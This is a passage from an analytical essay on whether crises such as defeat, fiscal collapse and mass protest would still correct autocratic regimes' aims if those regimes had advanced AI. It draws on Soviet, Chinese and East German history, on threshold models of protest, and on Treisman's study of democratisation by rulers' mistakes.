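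If a total defeat did happen, the occupier's task would depend greatly on the kind of AI the regime had used. MacArthur could govern through the Japanese ministries because their officials followed new orders once the emperor had told them to stop fighting. If a ruler-directed AI ran the ministries, an occupier who gained control of the ruler, or of his access to the system, would inherit a perfectly obedient government and might change its aims within days. A fixed-goal AI would keep working for the old aims under the occupation, as the officers who hoped to restore Germany's power did after 1918, and the occupier would have to find and remove every copy.

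AI could also leave few people with other aims to take over after a defeat. Hitler's government arrested Konrad Adenauer twice and held Kurt Schumacher in concentration camps for most of its twelve years in power, but both survived to lead political parties after the war, in Schumacher's case the Social Democrats. In 1945 Japanese police arrested Yoshida Shigeru, who later served as prime minister for seven years, for trying to end the war. Better surveillance might have found many more such people, and a more thorough regime might have killed them. A long period without defeat would have the same effect, more slowly. In 1945 every German over 35 had been old enough to vote under the Weimar Republic, and Japan had held competitive elections in the 1920s. If an AI had put off defeat for eighty years, the occupiers would have found hardly anyone who remembered how another system worked.

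## Fiscal collapse: the Soviet Union, and China's response to its example

The Soviet Union's crisis was a shortage of money, above all of the foreign currency it needed to buy food. Japan and Germany had changed course after foreign armies beat them, but nobody was going to invade the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1985.

### Grain, oil and debt

Yegor Gaidar, in *The Soviet Collapse* (2007), traces the collapse to Stalin, who took the peasants' land and ruined Soviet farming. Gaidar ran Russia's economic reforms in the early 1990s and later studied the Soviet government's papers. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, he reports, the state's grain collection stayed at about 65 million tons a year while the cities grew by 80 million people. The country imported grain to make up the difference and paid mainly with oil and gas, because few foreigners wanted Soviet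 machinery. Oil production in Western Siberia rose twelvefold in the twelve years after 1970. From the mid-1970s new wells yielded less for the same investment, but high world prices hid the decline.

In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop limiting its oil output to support the price. By the following summer oil had fallen from about $27 a barrel to not much more than $10. Gaidar's estimate that this lost the Soviet Union $20 billion a year is probably too high, because the country seems to have earned only about $15 billion a year from selling oil for hard currency even when prices were good. But a loss of $10 billion a year would still have been severe for a country that used oil revenue to buy grain.

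Gaidar describes three ways the leadership could have closed the gap. It could have charged Eastern Europe hard currency for oil and gas, and in effect given up the empire it had won in 1945. It could have cut food imports and rationed food as strictly as in wartime. Or it could have cut military production, which many cities depended on entirely. The leadership borrowed instead of doing any of these.

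Gorbachev's own decisions made the budget worse. In 1985 he restricted the sale of alcohol, a major source of tax revenue, and from 1988 a new law let state enterprises keep more of their profits and pay higher wages. The budget deficit rose from roughly 2–3% of GDP in 1985 to about 9% in 1988. The government covered much of it by printing money, and because it still fixed prices, people used the extra roubles to buy up the goods in the shops. Foreign debt rose from about $30 billion in 1985 to more than $60 billion in 1991.

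In 1989 the Soviet government tried to get a large loan from a group of 300 banks. Only five would take part, and they would have lent a twentieth of what it needed. Deutsche Bank warned that from then on the money could come only from Western governments. Gaidar writes that Gorbachev needed at least $100 billion and could not expect it if Soviet troops crushed demonstrations in Warsaw. When Gorbachev used force in the Baltic republics in January 1991, Western governments replied that he could do as he wished but should forget about the loan. That November the Soviet foreign trade bank reported that it had no money left.

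| Year | Money | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Saudi Arabia stops protecting the oil price | Gorbachev takes office |
| 1986 | Oil falls to near $10 a barrel | Gorbachev tries to speed up growth within the existing system |
| 1987 | Government borrows heavily abroad | Gorbachev proposes giving voters a choice of candidates |
| 1988 | Deficit reaches about 9% of GDP | Party conference agrees to contested elections for a new parliament |
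| 1989 | Foreign banks refuse a large loan | Voters defeat many party officials; communist governments fall across Eastern Europe |
| 1990 | State falls behind on payments to foreign suppliers | Parliament ends the party's monopoly on power; Russia and other republics declare sovereignty |
| 1991 | Foreign currency runs out | Coup fails in August; the Soviet Union dissolves in December |

The party agreed to contested elections a year before the banks refused to lend to Gorbachev. So an empty treasury didn't force that decision on him, although slow growth may have encouraged it. A City Journal review of Gaidar's book criticizes him for attributing the collapse to economic forces alone, and calls this an ironic kind of Marxism.

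### Money or ideas

The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, make a more careful case that economic causes help explain why the Soviet Union cut back its commitments abroad. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and it halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Britain had agonized before 1914 over a smaller gap, when it lagged Germany by 0.8 points. The Soviet Union also spent 15–20% of its GDP on defence, at least four times the American share. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest that material changes like these can sometimes help explain why a state's fundamental goals change.

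Robert English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that they neglect the influence of the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. In his book on the subject, he argues that Gorbachev's foreign policy resulted from an intellectual revolution, which he attributes to the rise of a liberal elite of academics and policy advisers.

Brooks and Wohlforth looked at Soviet hard-liners to separate the effect of economic pressure from the effect of ideas, since the hard-liners saw the same economic figures as Gorbachev but didn't share his ideas. If ideas were the main cause of the change in policy, the hard-liners should have had a different policy ready. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, their 2002 reply to English, Brooks and Wohlforth write that nobody has found one. English had offered the views of General Makhmut Gareev, but Gareev also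 wanted to cut back, by matching fewer American weapons, dropping Third World clients and staying out of Afghanistan. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, Gorbachev's defence minister, later said that there had been no alternative, though English suspects that Yazov went along for the sake of his career.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. English calls economic decline "clearly a necessary factor", and Brooks and Wohlforth say only that decline made retrenchment the most likely response, not the only possible one.

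Their test works well for foreign policy, but it leads to a different conclusion about the regime itself. Yazov accepted a smaller army, yet in August 1991 he sent tanks into Moscow to hold the Soviet Union together. He and Gorbachev largely agreed about what the country could afford, so the state of the economy can't explain why they disagreed about using force to save it.

### What the dates show

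The crisis can't have produced Gorbachev's ideas if they were older than it. Dufaud (2021), reviewing Sophie Momzikoff-Markoff's book on Gorbachev's circle, says that members of the circle began to formulate some of these ideas in the late 1960s, more than fifteen years before the oil price fell.

However, the economic problem is as old as the ideas. According to Trachtenberg (2014), in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Soviet leaders had known about it since the late 1960s. So the ideas came long before the money ran out but not clearly before the slowdown, and some of the new thinkers may well have been responding to the slowdown. Brooks and Wohlforth say they care less about where the ideas came from than about why sceptics accepted them. On that point, English agrees that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument.

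The Politburo's discussion of Poland on 10 December 1981 is better evidence for the economic side. Solidarity, the independent trade union movement, was threatening communist rule there. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his colleagues that Soviet troops would stay out "even if Poland falls under the control of Solidarity". One of his reasons was that Western sanctions would hurt the Soviet economy. Trachtenberg infers that the leadership had accepted the possible loss of Poland more than three years before Gorbachev took over. The historian Mark Kramer, who presented much of this evidence in English, found the remark hard to believe and thinks Andropov would never have done what Gorbachev did. Poland's own government imposed martial law three days later, so nobody found out whether Andropov meant it.

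Even if Gorbachev was giving up part of an empire, it was only part, and he did not intend to let Soviet voters remove the party. His adviser Anatoli Cherniaev says that every leader after Stalin more or less understood that the country needed a new approach to the West, but that none before Gorbachev could come up with a well-grounded new concept.

The survival of poorer communist states also counts against a purely economic explanation. Cuba's economy shrank by about a third after Soviet aid stopped, and famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s. Both regimes survived, though neither had to keep up with the United States militarily or hold fifteen republics together, so Brooks and Wohlforth could fairly reply that the pressures were different. Still, a regime can run out of money, and even food, without giving up its basic aims.

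### Choices and blunders

Some historians think the Soviet Union could have lasted much longer under another leader. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Stephen Kotkin describes a country in decline but under no immediate threat. Gorbachev's generation believed in a humane socialism, and in trying to revive it they weakened the party apparatus, which held the republics together. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) puts more blame on the economic reforms of 1987 and 1988, which in his view created much of the fiscal crisis, and on Gorbachev's reluctance to use force.

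Treisman, who thinks rulers' mistakes have led to most transitions to democracy, writes in Asterisk that the Soviet collapse "reeked of chaotic improvisation and serial blunders". When a journalist asked Gorbachev in 1990 whether he was moving left or right, he admitted he was "going around in circles". But Treisman doesn't count every choice that brings down a regime as a mistake. A ruler who puts avoiding bloodshed ahead of staying in power has made a deliberate choice.

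Gorbachev's alcohol campaign and badly designed enterprise law were mistakes, because he wanted a stronger economy and got a weaker one. He also wanted to keep the Soviet Union together, but he was mostly unwilling to kill people to do it. A good adviser could have saved him from the economic mistakes, but would not have made him as willing as Deng Xiaoping to use lethal force.

On balance, economics convincingly explains why the Soviet Union retreated from Eastern Europe, which it could no longer afford to control. It explains much less well why the Communist Party gave up its monopoly on power at home. That depended on Gorbachev being in charge, what he believed and how badly he misjudged the voters.

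### China changes its methods

Gaidar points out that China in 1980 resembled the Soviet Union of 1930 in income per head and in the small share of people who lived in towns. He thinks the Soviet Union could have taken the "Chinese path" itself in 1928–29. Nikolai Bukharin and Aleksei Rykov wanted to keep private farming and markets while the party kept political control, but Stalin chose to seize the peasants' grain.

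China took that path after Mao's death in 1976. Some poor villages began to divide the communes' land among households, and Deng's government let the practice spread. It also opened zones for foreign investors and allowed people to start small businesses. Deng set an explicit limit in March 1979, when he named four principles that nobody was to question, including the leadership of the Communist Party.

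In 1989 Deng had to enforce it. Prices had risen by almost a fifth the year before, and people resented official corruption. From April, students filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, favoured dialogue, but Deng and other party elders sent in the army, which killed at least several hundred people, and perhaps thousands, on the night of 3 June and the next day. Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

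Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into the city and went to prison for it. Other commanders obeyed Deng, but he couldn't have been certain beforehand that they would.

Western governments imposed sanctions on China, and its growth fell to about 4% for two years. China could bear this better than the Soviet Union because it grew nearly all its own grain. Many leaders then wanted to slow the reforms. Deng toured the south in 1992 to argue for speeding them up, and later that year the party adopted a "socialist market economy" as its goal.

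China also dealt with a fiscal weakness before it became a crisis. By 1993 the central government received only 22% of tax revenue, and the provinces kept the rest. Two Chinese scholars, Wang Shaoguang and Hu Angang, warned that such a weak central government might lose control of the country, as Yugoslavia's had. In 1994 Beijing took over the most important taxes, and its share rose to 56%. The Soviet government had faced a more extreme version of the same problem in 1991, when the republics withheld their taxes and it was too weak to make them pay.

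### Lessons from somebody else's collapse

The party had meanwhile been studying the Soviet failure, as David Shambaugh describes in *China's Communist Party: Atrophy and Adaptation* (2008). The first reports mostly blamed Gorbachev. Later ones found deeper causes in a stagnant economy, rigid doctrine, isolation from the world and party branches that had stopped functioning. Shambaugh connects these findings with the party's next reforms, in which it retrained its officials, rebuilt its local branches, retired leaders at set ages and admitted business owners.

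| | China in the mid-1970s | China in the mid-2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Communes | Households farm land on long contracts |
| Industry | State and collective firms | Private firms produce roughly half of output |
| Foreign trade | Very little | Among the world's largest exporters |
| Business owners | Class enemies | Eligible for party membership |
| Official priority | Class struggle | Economic growth and national strength |
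| Who chooses national leaders | Communist Party | Communist Party |
| Whom the army serves | Communist Party | Communist Party |

The Chinese Communist Party is the closest historical example of the kind of regime that Finnveden and MacAskill worry about. Without AI, it noticed problems, borrowed solutions from capitalist countries, made large concessions on everything except its own rule, and used force when those concessions weren't enough.

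The comparison with the Soviet Union has limits, because Gorbachev might have failed even if he had copied Deng's policies. Around four-fifths of Chinese people lived in the countryside when the reforms began, so letting them farm for themselves quickly made most of the country better off. By 1985 most Soviet citizens lived in towns, and many farm workers had never run their own farms. About half of Soviet citizens weren't ethnic Russians, whereas more than 90% of China's people are Han Chinese.

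Shambaugh doubted that the party could keep adapting, and in 2015 he wrote that the endgame of communist rule in China had begun. Eleven years later the party is still in power, but its view of the Soviet collapse has changed. In a speech to officials in December 2012, Xi Jinping reportedly blamed the collapse on wavering beliefs and the party's loss of control over the army, and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. He saw a case for discipline in the same events that earlier researchers had taken as a case for flexibility, and neither he nor they drew the lesson that a party might deserve to lose power.

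The crisis that corrected the Soviet regime's aims made China's regime more determined to protect its own. This complicates the claim that crises are the main source of correction, since surviving autocrats can also study each one. A single world government would find it harder to learn this way, because it would have no other government's collapse to study. An AI might simulate such failures instead, if it had enough records of real ones.

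### Whether China's aims changed after all

The changes in that table seem to go beyond methods. Mao wanted to abolish class differences, and during the Cultural Revolution he was willing to wreck much of the party to do it. The party that once persecuted shopkeepers now has billionaires as members. These changes have mattered far more to most Chinese people than a constitutional amendment would have.

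The objection is right about the party's economic aims. In December 1978 its leadership replaced class struggle with modernisation as the party's central task, and political persecution fell enormously. That was a correction, even though Chinese citizens gained no power to remove their rulers. Neither a lost war nor a fiscal crisis forced the change. The Cultural Revolution had exhausted the country and Mao had died, which fits Caplan's view that succession causes much of the change in such regimes. An AI that prevented defeats and fiscal crises might still leave room for changes like this one, provided that rulers kept dying and their successors could give the orders.

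But the party put keeping power above its other aims throughout. In 1989 its leaders had to choose between party rule and good relations with the countries that were helping China grow, and they chose party rule. The improvement also depended on what later leaders wanted. From 2017 the government detained up to a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and no voter or court in China could stop it.

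### What a better forecast would have done for Gorbachev

Soviet leaders already had many of the warnings they needed. Oil experts told them that output in Western Siberia couldn't keep rising so fast without serious technical problems. But the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, still used to call the head of the region's oil industry and ask for another three million tons of oil because the bread situation was awful.

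With an accurate forecast of the oil price, which it lacked, the Soviet government could have saved money in the good years, as Russia later did with its Stabilization Fund. But Gaidar estimated in 2007 that Russia's savings would keep the country stable for only two to three years if prices fell. Oil stayed fairly cheap for most of the fifteen years after 1985, so savings would have given Gorbachev time but not solved the problem.

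He would have had to use that time to raise food prices, which Soviet leaders were afraid to do. In 1962 a rise in meat and butter prices had set off a strike in the city of Novocherkassk, and troops had killed more than twenty people. The government left most basic food prices alone until 1991, and the cost of the subsidies kept growing. A capable AI might have worked out how to raise prices in stages and compensate poor families. These measures, together with a reserve fund and a better enterprise law, could plausibly have kept the Soviet Union solvent for many more years with the party still in charge.

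Forecasts might also have discredited some of the old aims sooner. In 1961 the party promised to overtake American production per head by 1970 and to build the basis of a communist society by 1980. A good economic model could have shown at the time that neither would happen, and a leadership that believed it might have turned to markets twenty years before China did. No forecast of grain or oil could discredit the aim of party rule in this way, because the party achieves that aim as long as it governs.

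Suppose that in 1987 an AI had told Gorbachev that contested elections would end party rule in three years and the country in four. What he would have done is hard to know, but his later regrets offer some evidence, since hindsight is the closest anyone can come to a perfect forecast. Treisman mentions that in 2011 Gorbachev listed five mistakes when asked. He told the Guardian that year that he should have left the Communist Party earlier, and he also regretted not reforming the union sooner. These regrets suggest he would have given up party rule faster and tried harder to save the country. But by then he had lived with the result for twenty years. In 1987 he still thought he was returning to Lenin's ideas, and he might have cancelled the elections.

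A forecast of the Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 would have mattered most before Gorbachev became leader. The Politburo chose him in March 1985 because its members wanted somebody energetic to revive the economy. If they had foreseen the collapse, they would almost certainly have chosen somebody else.

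## Mass protest: East Germany in 1989

Between early October and early December 1989, East Germany's Communist party lost its leader, the Berlin Wall and its constitutional right to rule. Hardly anyone had foreseen this, although the party's leaders had a large secret police force to warn them. By 1988 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after the regime fell. That was roughly one person in 57 in a country of 16 million. Stasi officers opened letters, listened in on critics, secretly searched their flats and disrupted opposition groups.

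### What the Stasi knew

The Stasi knew its organised opponents well. In a report of 1 June 1989, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images, it counted 160 groups with about 2,500 members in all, and blamed them on enemies abroad. That summer, the party's leaders still saw their country as an island of stability while other Eastern Bloc countries were reforming, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents.

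Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, was less sure. Stasi-Mediathek's *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen* shows that at the end of August he asked one of his regional chiefs whether "17 June" was about to break out. He meant the 1953 uprising, which Soviet tanks had crushed. The officer told him that it wouldn't happen, because they were there to prevent it.

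The Stasi's reports grew franker in the autumn. *Herbst '89 im Blick der Stasi* (Münkel, 2024) collects the secret ones that went to the party leadership. On 11 September, the Stasi warned that party members now talked about the country in almost the same way as everybody else. By 9 October, it was telling the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that New Forum, a month-old opposition group, had wide support. The Stasi had noticed and reported the discontent, but it couldn't say how many people would protest, or when.

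### Leipzig on 9 October

On Mondays people met at a Leipzig church to pray for peace. The Independent reports that attendance grew from about 600 in late 1988 to 4,000 in September 1989. Tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving for the West that summer through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. On 4 September some of the congregation unfolded a banner demanding an open country. The police beat people and locked them up, but up to 20,000 marched on 2 October.

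The regime meant to stop the next march, according to the historian Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. On 8 October Erich Honecker, the party leader, ordered that any further riots "are to be prevented from the outset". Leipzig's police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 police, Stasi men, soldiers and factory militia, plus 5,000 party members and officials assigned to argue with the crowd. If a march formed anyway, his forces were to split it, surround the pieces and arrest the leaders.

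Officials also tried to scare people into staying at home. They openly threatened to use firearms, and people learned that hospitals had cleared whole wards and stocked extra blood, as Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* describes. Nobody could rule out a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier, which the East German government had welcomed.

The police had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators. More than 70,000 came, and officials watching on a live video link in Berlin had the impression that they appeared from every corner within fifteen minutes. At 6:35 pm Straßenburg got the interior minister's agreement that his men would only protect themselves. The acting party chief in Leipzig, Helmut Hackenberg, ordered them to leave the marchers alone unless attacked. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, Honecker's deputy, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station,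 but the march had passed the station by the time Krenz called back. Krenz later claimed that he gave the order not to intervene, but according to Hertle's timeline the men in Leipzig had made the decision without him.

The police forecast of the crowd's size was too low by less than a third. That isn't a terrible error for a crowd with no membership list, but it was enough to make a plan that depended on pushing the crowd off a ring road fail.

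### Why revolts are hard to foresee

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers a simple explanation of how such crowds form. Each person joins once he sees a certain number or share of other people taking part. That number or share is his threshold, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for him.

If ten people in a square have protest thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, all ten end up protesting. The person with threshold 0 starts without waiting for anyone, the person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on. But if the second person is slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, the first person protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters.

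The average threshold is 4.5 in one square and 4.6 in the other, and a survey would find almost no difference between the two groups. A reporter would still describe a radical crowd in one square and a troublemaker surrounded by solid citizens in the other.

The economist Timur Kuran explains why governments, and even protesters themselves, can't see the thresholds. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls it preference falsification when people publicly support something they privately dislike. In his model, *x* is a person's private view, from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's, and *S* is the share of people he expects to side openly with the opposition. He sides with it himself when

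F(*S*) + N(*x*) > f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*).

*F* and *f* are what he gains socially from backing the opposition and the government, respectively, and each grows with the number of people on that side. *N* is what he gains from being honest, and it is larger the closer his public position is to his private one. As *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks until he switches. The value of *S* at which he switches is his threshold, and it is lower the more he privately dislikes the government.

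A government that most people detest can therefore look unshakeable, because people hide their hatred of it from each other. Kuran published this argument before the Wall fell, with Iran as his most important case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy ended, a CIA study had found the Shah very secure. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extends the argument to Eastern Europe and predicts that revolutions will keep surprising the world. In an Allensbach institute survey in early 1990, about three-quarters of East Germans said that a year earlier they had not expected anything like the revolution.

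The model proves little by itself, because nobody can observe the thresholds and some set of them will fit any crowd that forms or fails to form. The extreme sensitivity in the example also depends on everybody following his threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the result less sensitive and easier to predict. Suppose that in the second square each of the two people with threshold 2 has a 10% chance each week of joining the lone protester on impulse. The chance that at least one of them joins, which brings in everybody else, is then 19% in any week and 88% over ten weeks. Leipzig had a protest at the same time and place every Monday, so people had many chances to act on impulse. An AI might have worked out that a very large march was likely that autumn without knowing which Monday.

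### What a regime could do about thresholds

A regime with AI could interfere with this process in several ways. The table applies some of them to the original ten people.

| What the regime does | Thresholds that remain | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 9 | 10 |
| Hides the first protester from the others | 0 to 9 | 1 |
| Arrests the person with threshold 0 beforehand | 1 to 9 | 0 |
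| Arrests the person with threshold 5 beforehand | 0 to 4 and 6 to 9 | 5 |
| Frightens everybody into waiting for one more person | 1 to 10 | 0 |

To hide turnout, a regime needs only data and control of the channels that carry news. Mielke had told his officers to keep Western journalists from reporting the demonstrations, but two East Berliners filmed the march of 9 October from a church tower, and West German television showed it the next day. An AI that screened every upload could probably have stopped the film. It would have had more trouble hiding the march from the people of Leipzig, or hiding the empty desks of colleagues who had left for the West. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* identifies emigration, along with the demonstrations, as a key cause of the regime's fall. Emigration is also convincing evidence of a person's private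 views, since few people give up their home to express a view they don't hold.

First movers are easy to remove once they have acted. Cameras can identify someone who has unfolded a banner, and arresting him takes away what others would have learned from seeing him act again. *Regime change* (Bueno de Mesquita 2017) models this with violent vanguards, whose public attacks affect whether other people mobilise only through the information they convey. But the Stasi already had a list of 2,500 activists, who would have made up less than 4% of the crowd in Leipzig on 9 October even if all of them had gone. Most of the other marchers had done nothing to get on a list, and finding them in advance would have required knowing what they would do once others had started. In the table, the regime halves the protest by arresting the person with threshold 5, but he looks just like his neighbours until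 four or five others are in the street.

A regime can raise thresholds without knowing anything about individuals, as East Germany tried to do with its threats. But to judge how much fear is enough, it needs to know what people privately think and whether a threat is making them angrier, which would lower their thresholds again. On 9 October the threats kept some people at home, but the police still faced the largest crowd so far.

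When people conceal their views, they create a serious obstacle for a regime that wants to get by on small concessions and little force. But a regime willing to frighten everyone far more than necessary doesn't need to know what people privately think, at least as long as its forces will carry out the threat.

An AI could also learn something about private views from surveys. The Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig had surveyed young East Germans for years, and its unpublished results showed their attachment to the state falling sharply in the late 1980s. *Now out of Never* draws on those results. But a man who tells a pollster that he dislikes the government hasn't said how many marchers he would need to see before joining them. He may never have thought about it, and then even a perfect lie detector couldn't find the number. The AI would have to predict how he would behave in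 a situation he had never been in.

### The people who had to carry out the orders

Hertle reports that on 9 October five of the regime's militia units in Leipzig turned out at between 40% and 58% of their strength, because the other men had stayed at home or joined the demonstrators. The next day the police's political department reported that many officers thought police methods could no longer deal with the protests.

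Machines would have turned up for duty, and leaflets would not have swayed them. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* reports that local activists addressed 30,000 leaflets to both demonstrators and security forces. If people had known that nobody in the opposing line could be talked out of shooting, many would have had higher thresholds for joining the protest, and the crowd might have been much smaller from the start.

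But Straßenburg's problem was partly physical. He had one man for about every nine marchers and saw no way to move them. Automated forces would have had to be more numerous, better equipped, or programmed to kill people on a scale his plan had not called for. It isn't clear that anyone in Berlin would have ordered that. Honecker could not be reached that evening, and Krenz took too long to answer. If the machines had needed a ruler's decision, they might have waited at the station while the march went by, just as the police did. If they had carried out Honecker's instruction of the day before, nobody would have had to decide while watching the crowd live. What a regime programmed its forces to do when no order came could therefore matter as much as whether they obeyed orders.

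The same thing happened at the Wall a month later. On the evening of 9 November a party spokesman announced by mistake that new travel rules applied at once, and people heard that the gates were open, though they were still shut. Tens of thousands went to see. Major (2014) recounts in *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall* that a border officer at one crossing, Harald Jäger, ignored his orders and let them through. An automatic gate would have stayed closed, but it would not have made the crowd go home, so someone would still have had to choose between opening it and using force.

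The regime also depended on the Soviet army, which had saved it in 1953. The army still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany in 1989, but Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. *Now out of Never* suggests that the speed of the revolution helped, because with more time Soviet conservatives might have removed Gorbachev and sent in the army, though this is speculation. An automated army of its own would have freed the regime from its dependence on Moscow, unless Moscow had supplied the machines and could switch them off.

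Most Chinese soldiers obeyed orders in the Beijing massacre, so these refusals don't show that a regime always needs machines to put down protests by force. Machines would matter most to a regime like East Germany's, whose own people had begun to doubt it.

### What the party believed and what it gave up

The party changed a great deal in two months, but there is little sign that its leaders changed their minds about who should rule. On 17 October members of the Politburo around Krenz, joined by Mielke, forced Honecker out. The day before, Mielke had sent Krenz a Stasi report on the public's low opinion of the leadership, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Schreiben Mielkes an Krenz mit Information*. Good information reached the top in this case, and one faction used it to replace the ruler while trying to save the regime. An AI that answered only to Honecker would not have given Krenz this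 help and might have warned Honecker about the plot.

Krenz promised reform, and the leadership permitted a huge demonstration in East Berlin on 4 November. But Mielke told the Stasi to discourage people from going. On 6 November up to 500,000 people marched in Leipzig, where local party leaders tried and failed to present themselves as the heads of the reform movement. The marchers now wanted free elections and less power for the party.

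Party rule was the regime's basic aim, judged by what its leaders kept when they couldn't keep everything. They gave up Honecker first, then the travel restrictions, and held on to the party's leading role until parliament removed it from the constitution on 1 December. Krenz and the rest of the leadership resigned two days later. A party congress formally broke with Stalinism only after that, under a new and younger leader. East Germans could now vote their rulers out, and in the free election of March 1990 the renamed party won 16%. This correction came mainly from replacing the leaders rather than from their rethinking, and the officials who did rethink the party's aims had little power left.

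An earlier and better-chosen concession might not have saved the regime. East Germans wanted above all to travel, and the party had built the Wall in 1961 because around three million people had already left. An AI asked for the smallest concession that would keep people off the streets might well have picked free travel. But unless the AI could also have made life at home attractive enough for people to stay, free travel would have threatened the regime as much as the marches did.

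## How often crises have led to freer government

Japan, Germany, the Soviet Union and East Germany are famous cases because they changed a great deal, so they can't show how often a crisis improves a regime's aims. Nobody seems to have counted changes in basic aims, but political scientists have counted democratisations, in which a country moves towards choosing its rulers in competitive elections.

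Democratisation is only a stand-in for a change of basic aims. China's turn away from class struggle in 1978 doesn't count as democratisation, although it greatly reduced political persecution. Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) lists Thailand seven times between 1969 and 2011, because its generals kept taking power back. It omits East Germany, presumably because the country ceased to exist within a year of its revolution. Still, democratisation gives people more power to remove their rulers, which is one of the two tests for a correction.

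### Two hundred years of mistakes

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, looked at every episode since 1800 that counts as a democratisation under at least one of eight definitions. Some definitions require a large rise on a scale of democracy within three years. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as free elections in which at least half of men can vote, and some require both. He found 316 episodes and dropped 46 in which he could find no real reform, leaving 270. In Chile in 1909, for example, more men could vote only because more had learned to read and so passed the literacy test.

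He wrote a history of each episode, using more than 2,000 sources in all, and compared it with five theories of why rulers might choose democracy. Rulers might want to head off a revolution by promising to share wealth, win new voters for their own party, persuade citizens to fight in a war, reduce patronage, or settle a long deadlock between rival groups. He rated how well each theory fitted on a five-point scale, and counted a theory only if it "probably" or "very probably" fitted.

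At least one theory of deliberate choice fitted 22–39% of episodes, depending on the definition, so such choices may explain up to about a third. The most common motive was settling a deadlock, at 16% on average. Mistakes by rulers contributed to 67–85% of episodes. The two groups overlap because a ruler can make a mistake first and bargain later, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile. Treisman also sorted each episode into a single category. On average, 74% came about by mistake and 23% by deliberate choice. In the other 3%, the ruler fell without making a clear mistake.

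By a mistake he means a choice that served the ruler's own purposes less well than another choice open to him at the time. He sorts them into ten types:

| Mistake | Average share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security forces | 26% | Paraguay's Alfredo Stroessner reshuffled disloyal officers but left them in command of troops |
| Repression that backfired | 22% | Police shootings in Bangladesh in 1990 set off nationwide protests |
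| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Pinochet held a vote on his own rule and lost |
| Failure of domestic policy | 18% | Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| Failure of foreign policy | 17% | Argentina's generals invaded the Falkland Islands, expecting Britain not to fight |
| Dividing civilian supporters | 15% | Argentina's Juan Perón picked a fight with the Catholic Church |
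| Refusing useful concessions | 13% | France's Louis-Philippe refused even a small extension of the vote in 1848 |
| Too little repression or surveillance | 12% | Some rulers went on holiday while unrest spread |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% | Sudan's Ibrahim Abboud let students hold political debates and lost power within weeks |
| Choosing a leader who wouldn't defend the regime | 8% | Spain's Francisco Franco named Juan Carlos as his successor |

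The shares add up to more than 74% because half of the episodes contained two or more mistakes.

AI would help rulers avoid some of these mistakes more than others. With a good forecast, Pinochet could have known that he would lose the 1988 plebiscite. The most common mistake, alienating the army, would hardly matter to a ruler whose soldiers were obedient machines. But better information wouldn't have helped Franco much if Juan Carlos hadn't yet decided what he would do as king.

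### Greece in 1974

A group of colonels had ruled Greece since 1967. In November 1973 their troops crushed a student protest at the Athens Polytechnic, killing at least 34 people. A hardliner, Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, then overthrew the junta's leader, who he feared would liberalise. In July 1974 Ioannidis backed a coup in Cyprus by nationalists who wanted to unite the island with Greece. On 19 July an American envoy, Joseph Sisco, met Ioannidis in Athens to ask what the Greeks would do to calm the Turks. Ioannidis left after 15 minutes, and Turkey invaded Cyprus the next day.

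On 21 July an aide told the heads of the armed forces that Ioannidis had decided to attack Turkey "on all fronts". They knew the army wasn't ready and refused. Senior officers forced Ioannidis out and recalled Konstantinos Karamanlis, a centre-right politician, to lead a civilian government.

None of the five theories fits this case. Ioannidis did not intend to share power, and the officers who replaced him wanted to avoid a war rather than find people to fight one. Treisman is very confident that two mistakes mattered: the Cyprus coup and the order that provoked the mutiny. He is unsure about the killings at the Polytechnic because they first brought a harsher man to power.

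On 16 July, four days before Turkey invaded, Ioannidis told an American diplomat that his hasty decision "might have been stupid". He may not have meant it, but he could not have been reacting to the invasion.

An AI could have warned Ioannidis that Turkey would invade, but he had already walked out on an envoy who was trying to prevent an invasion. Removing one kind of mistake can also make another do more damage. If obedient machines had attacked Turkey for him, he would have avoided a mutiny, but Greece might then have lost a much bigger war.

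### Judging decisions by how they turned out

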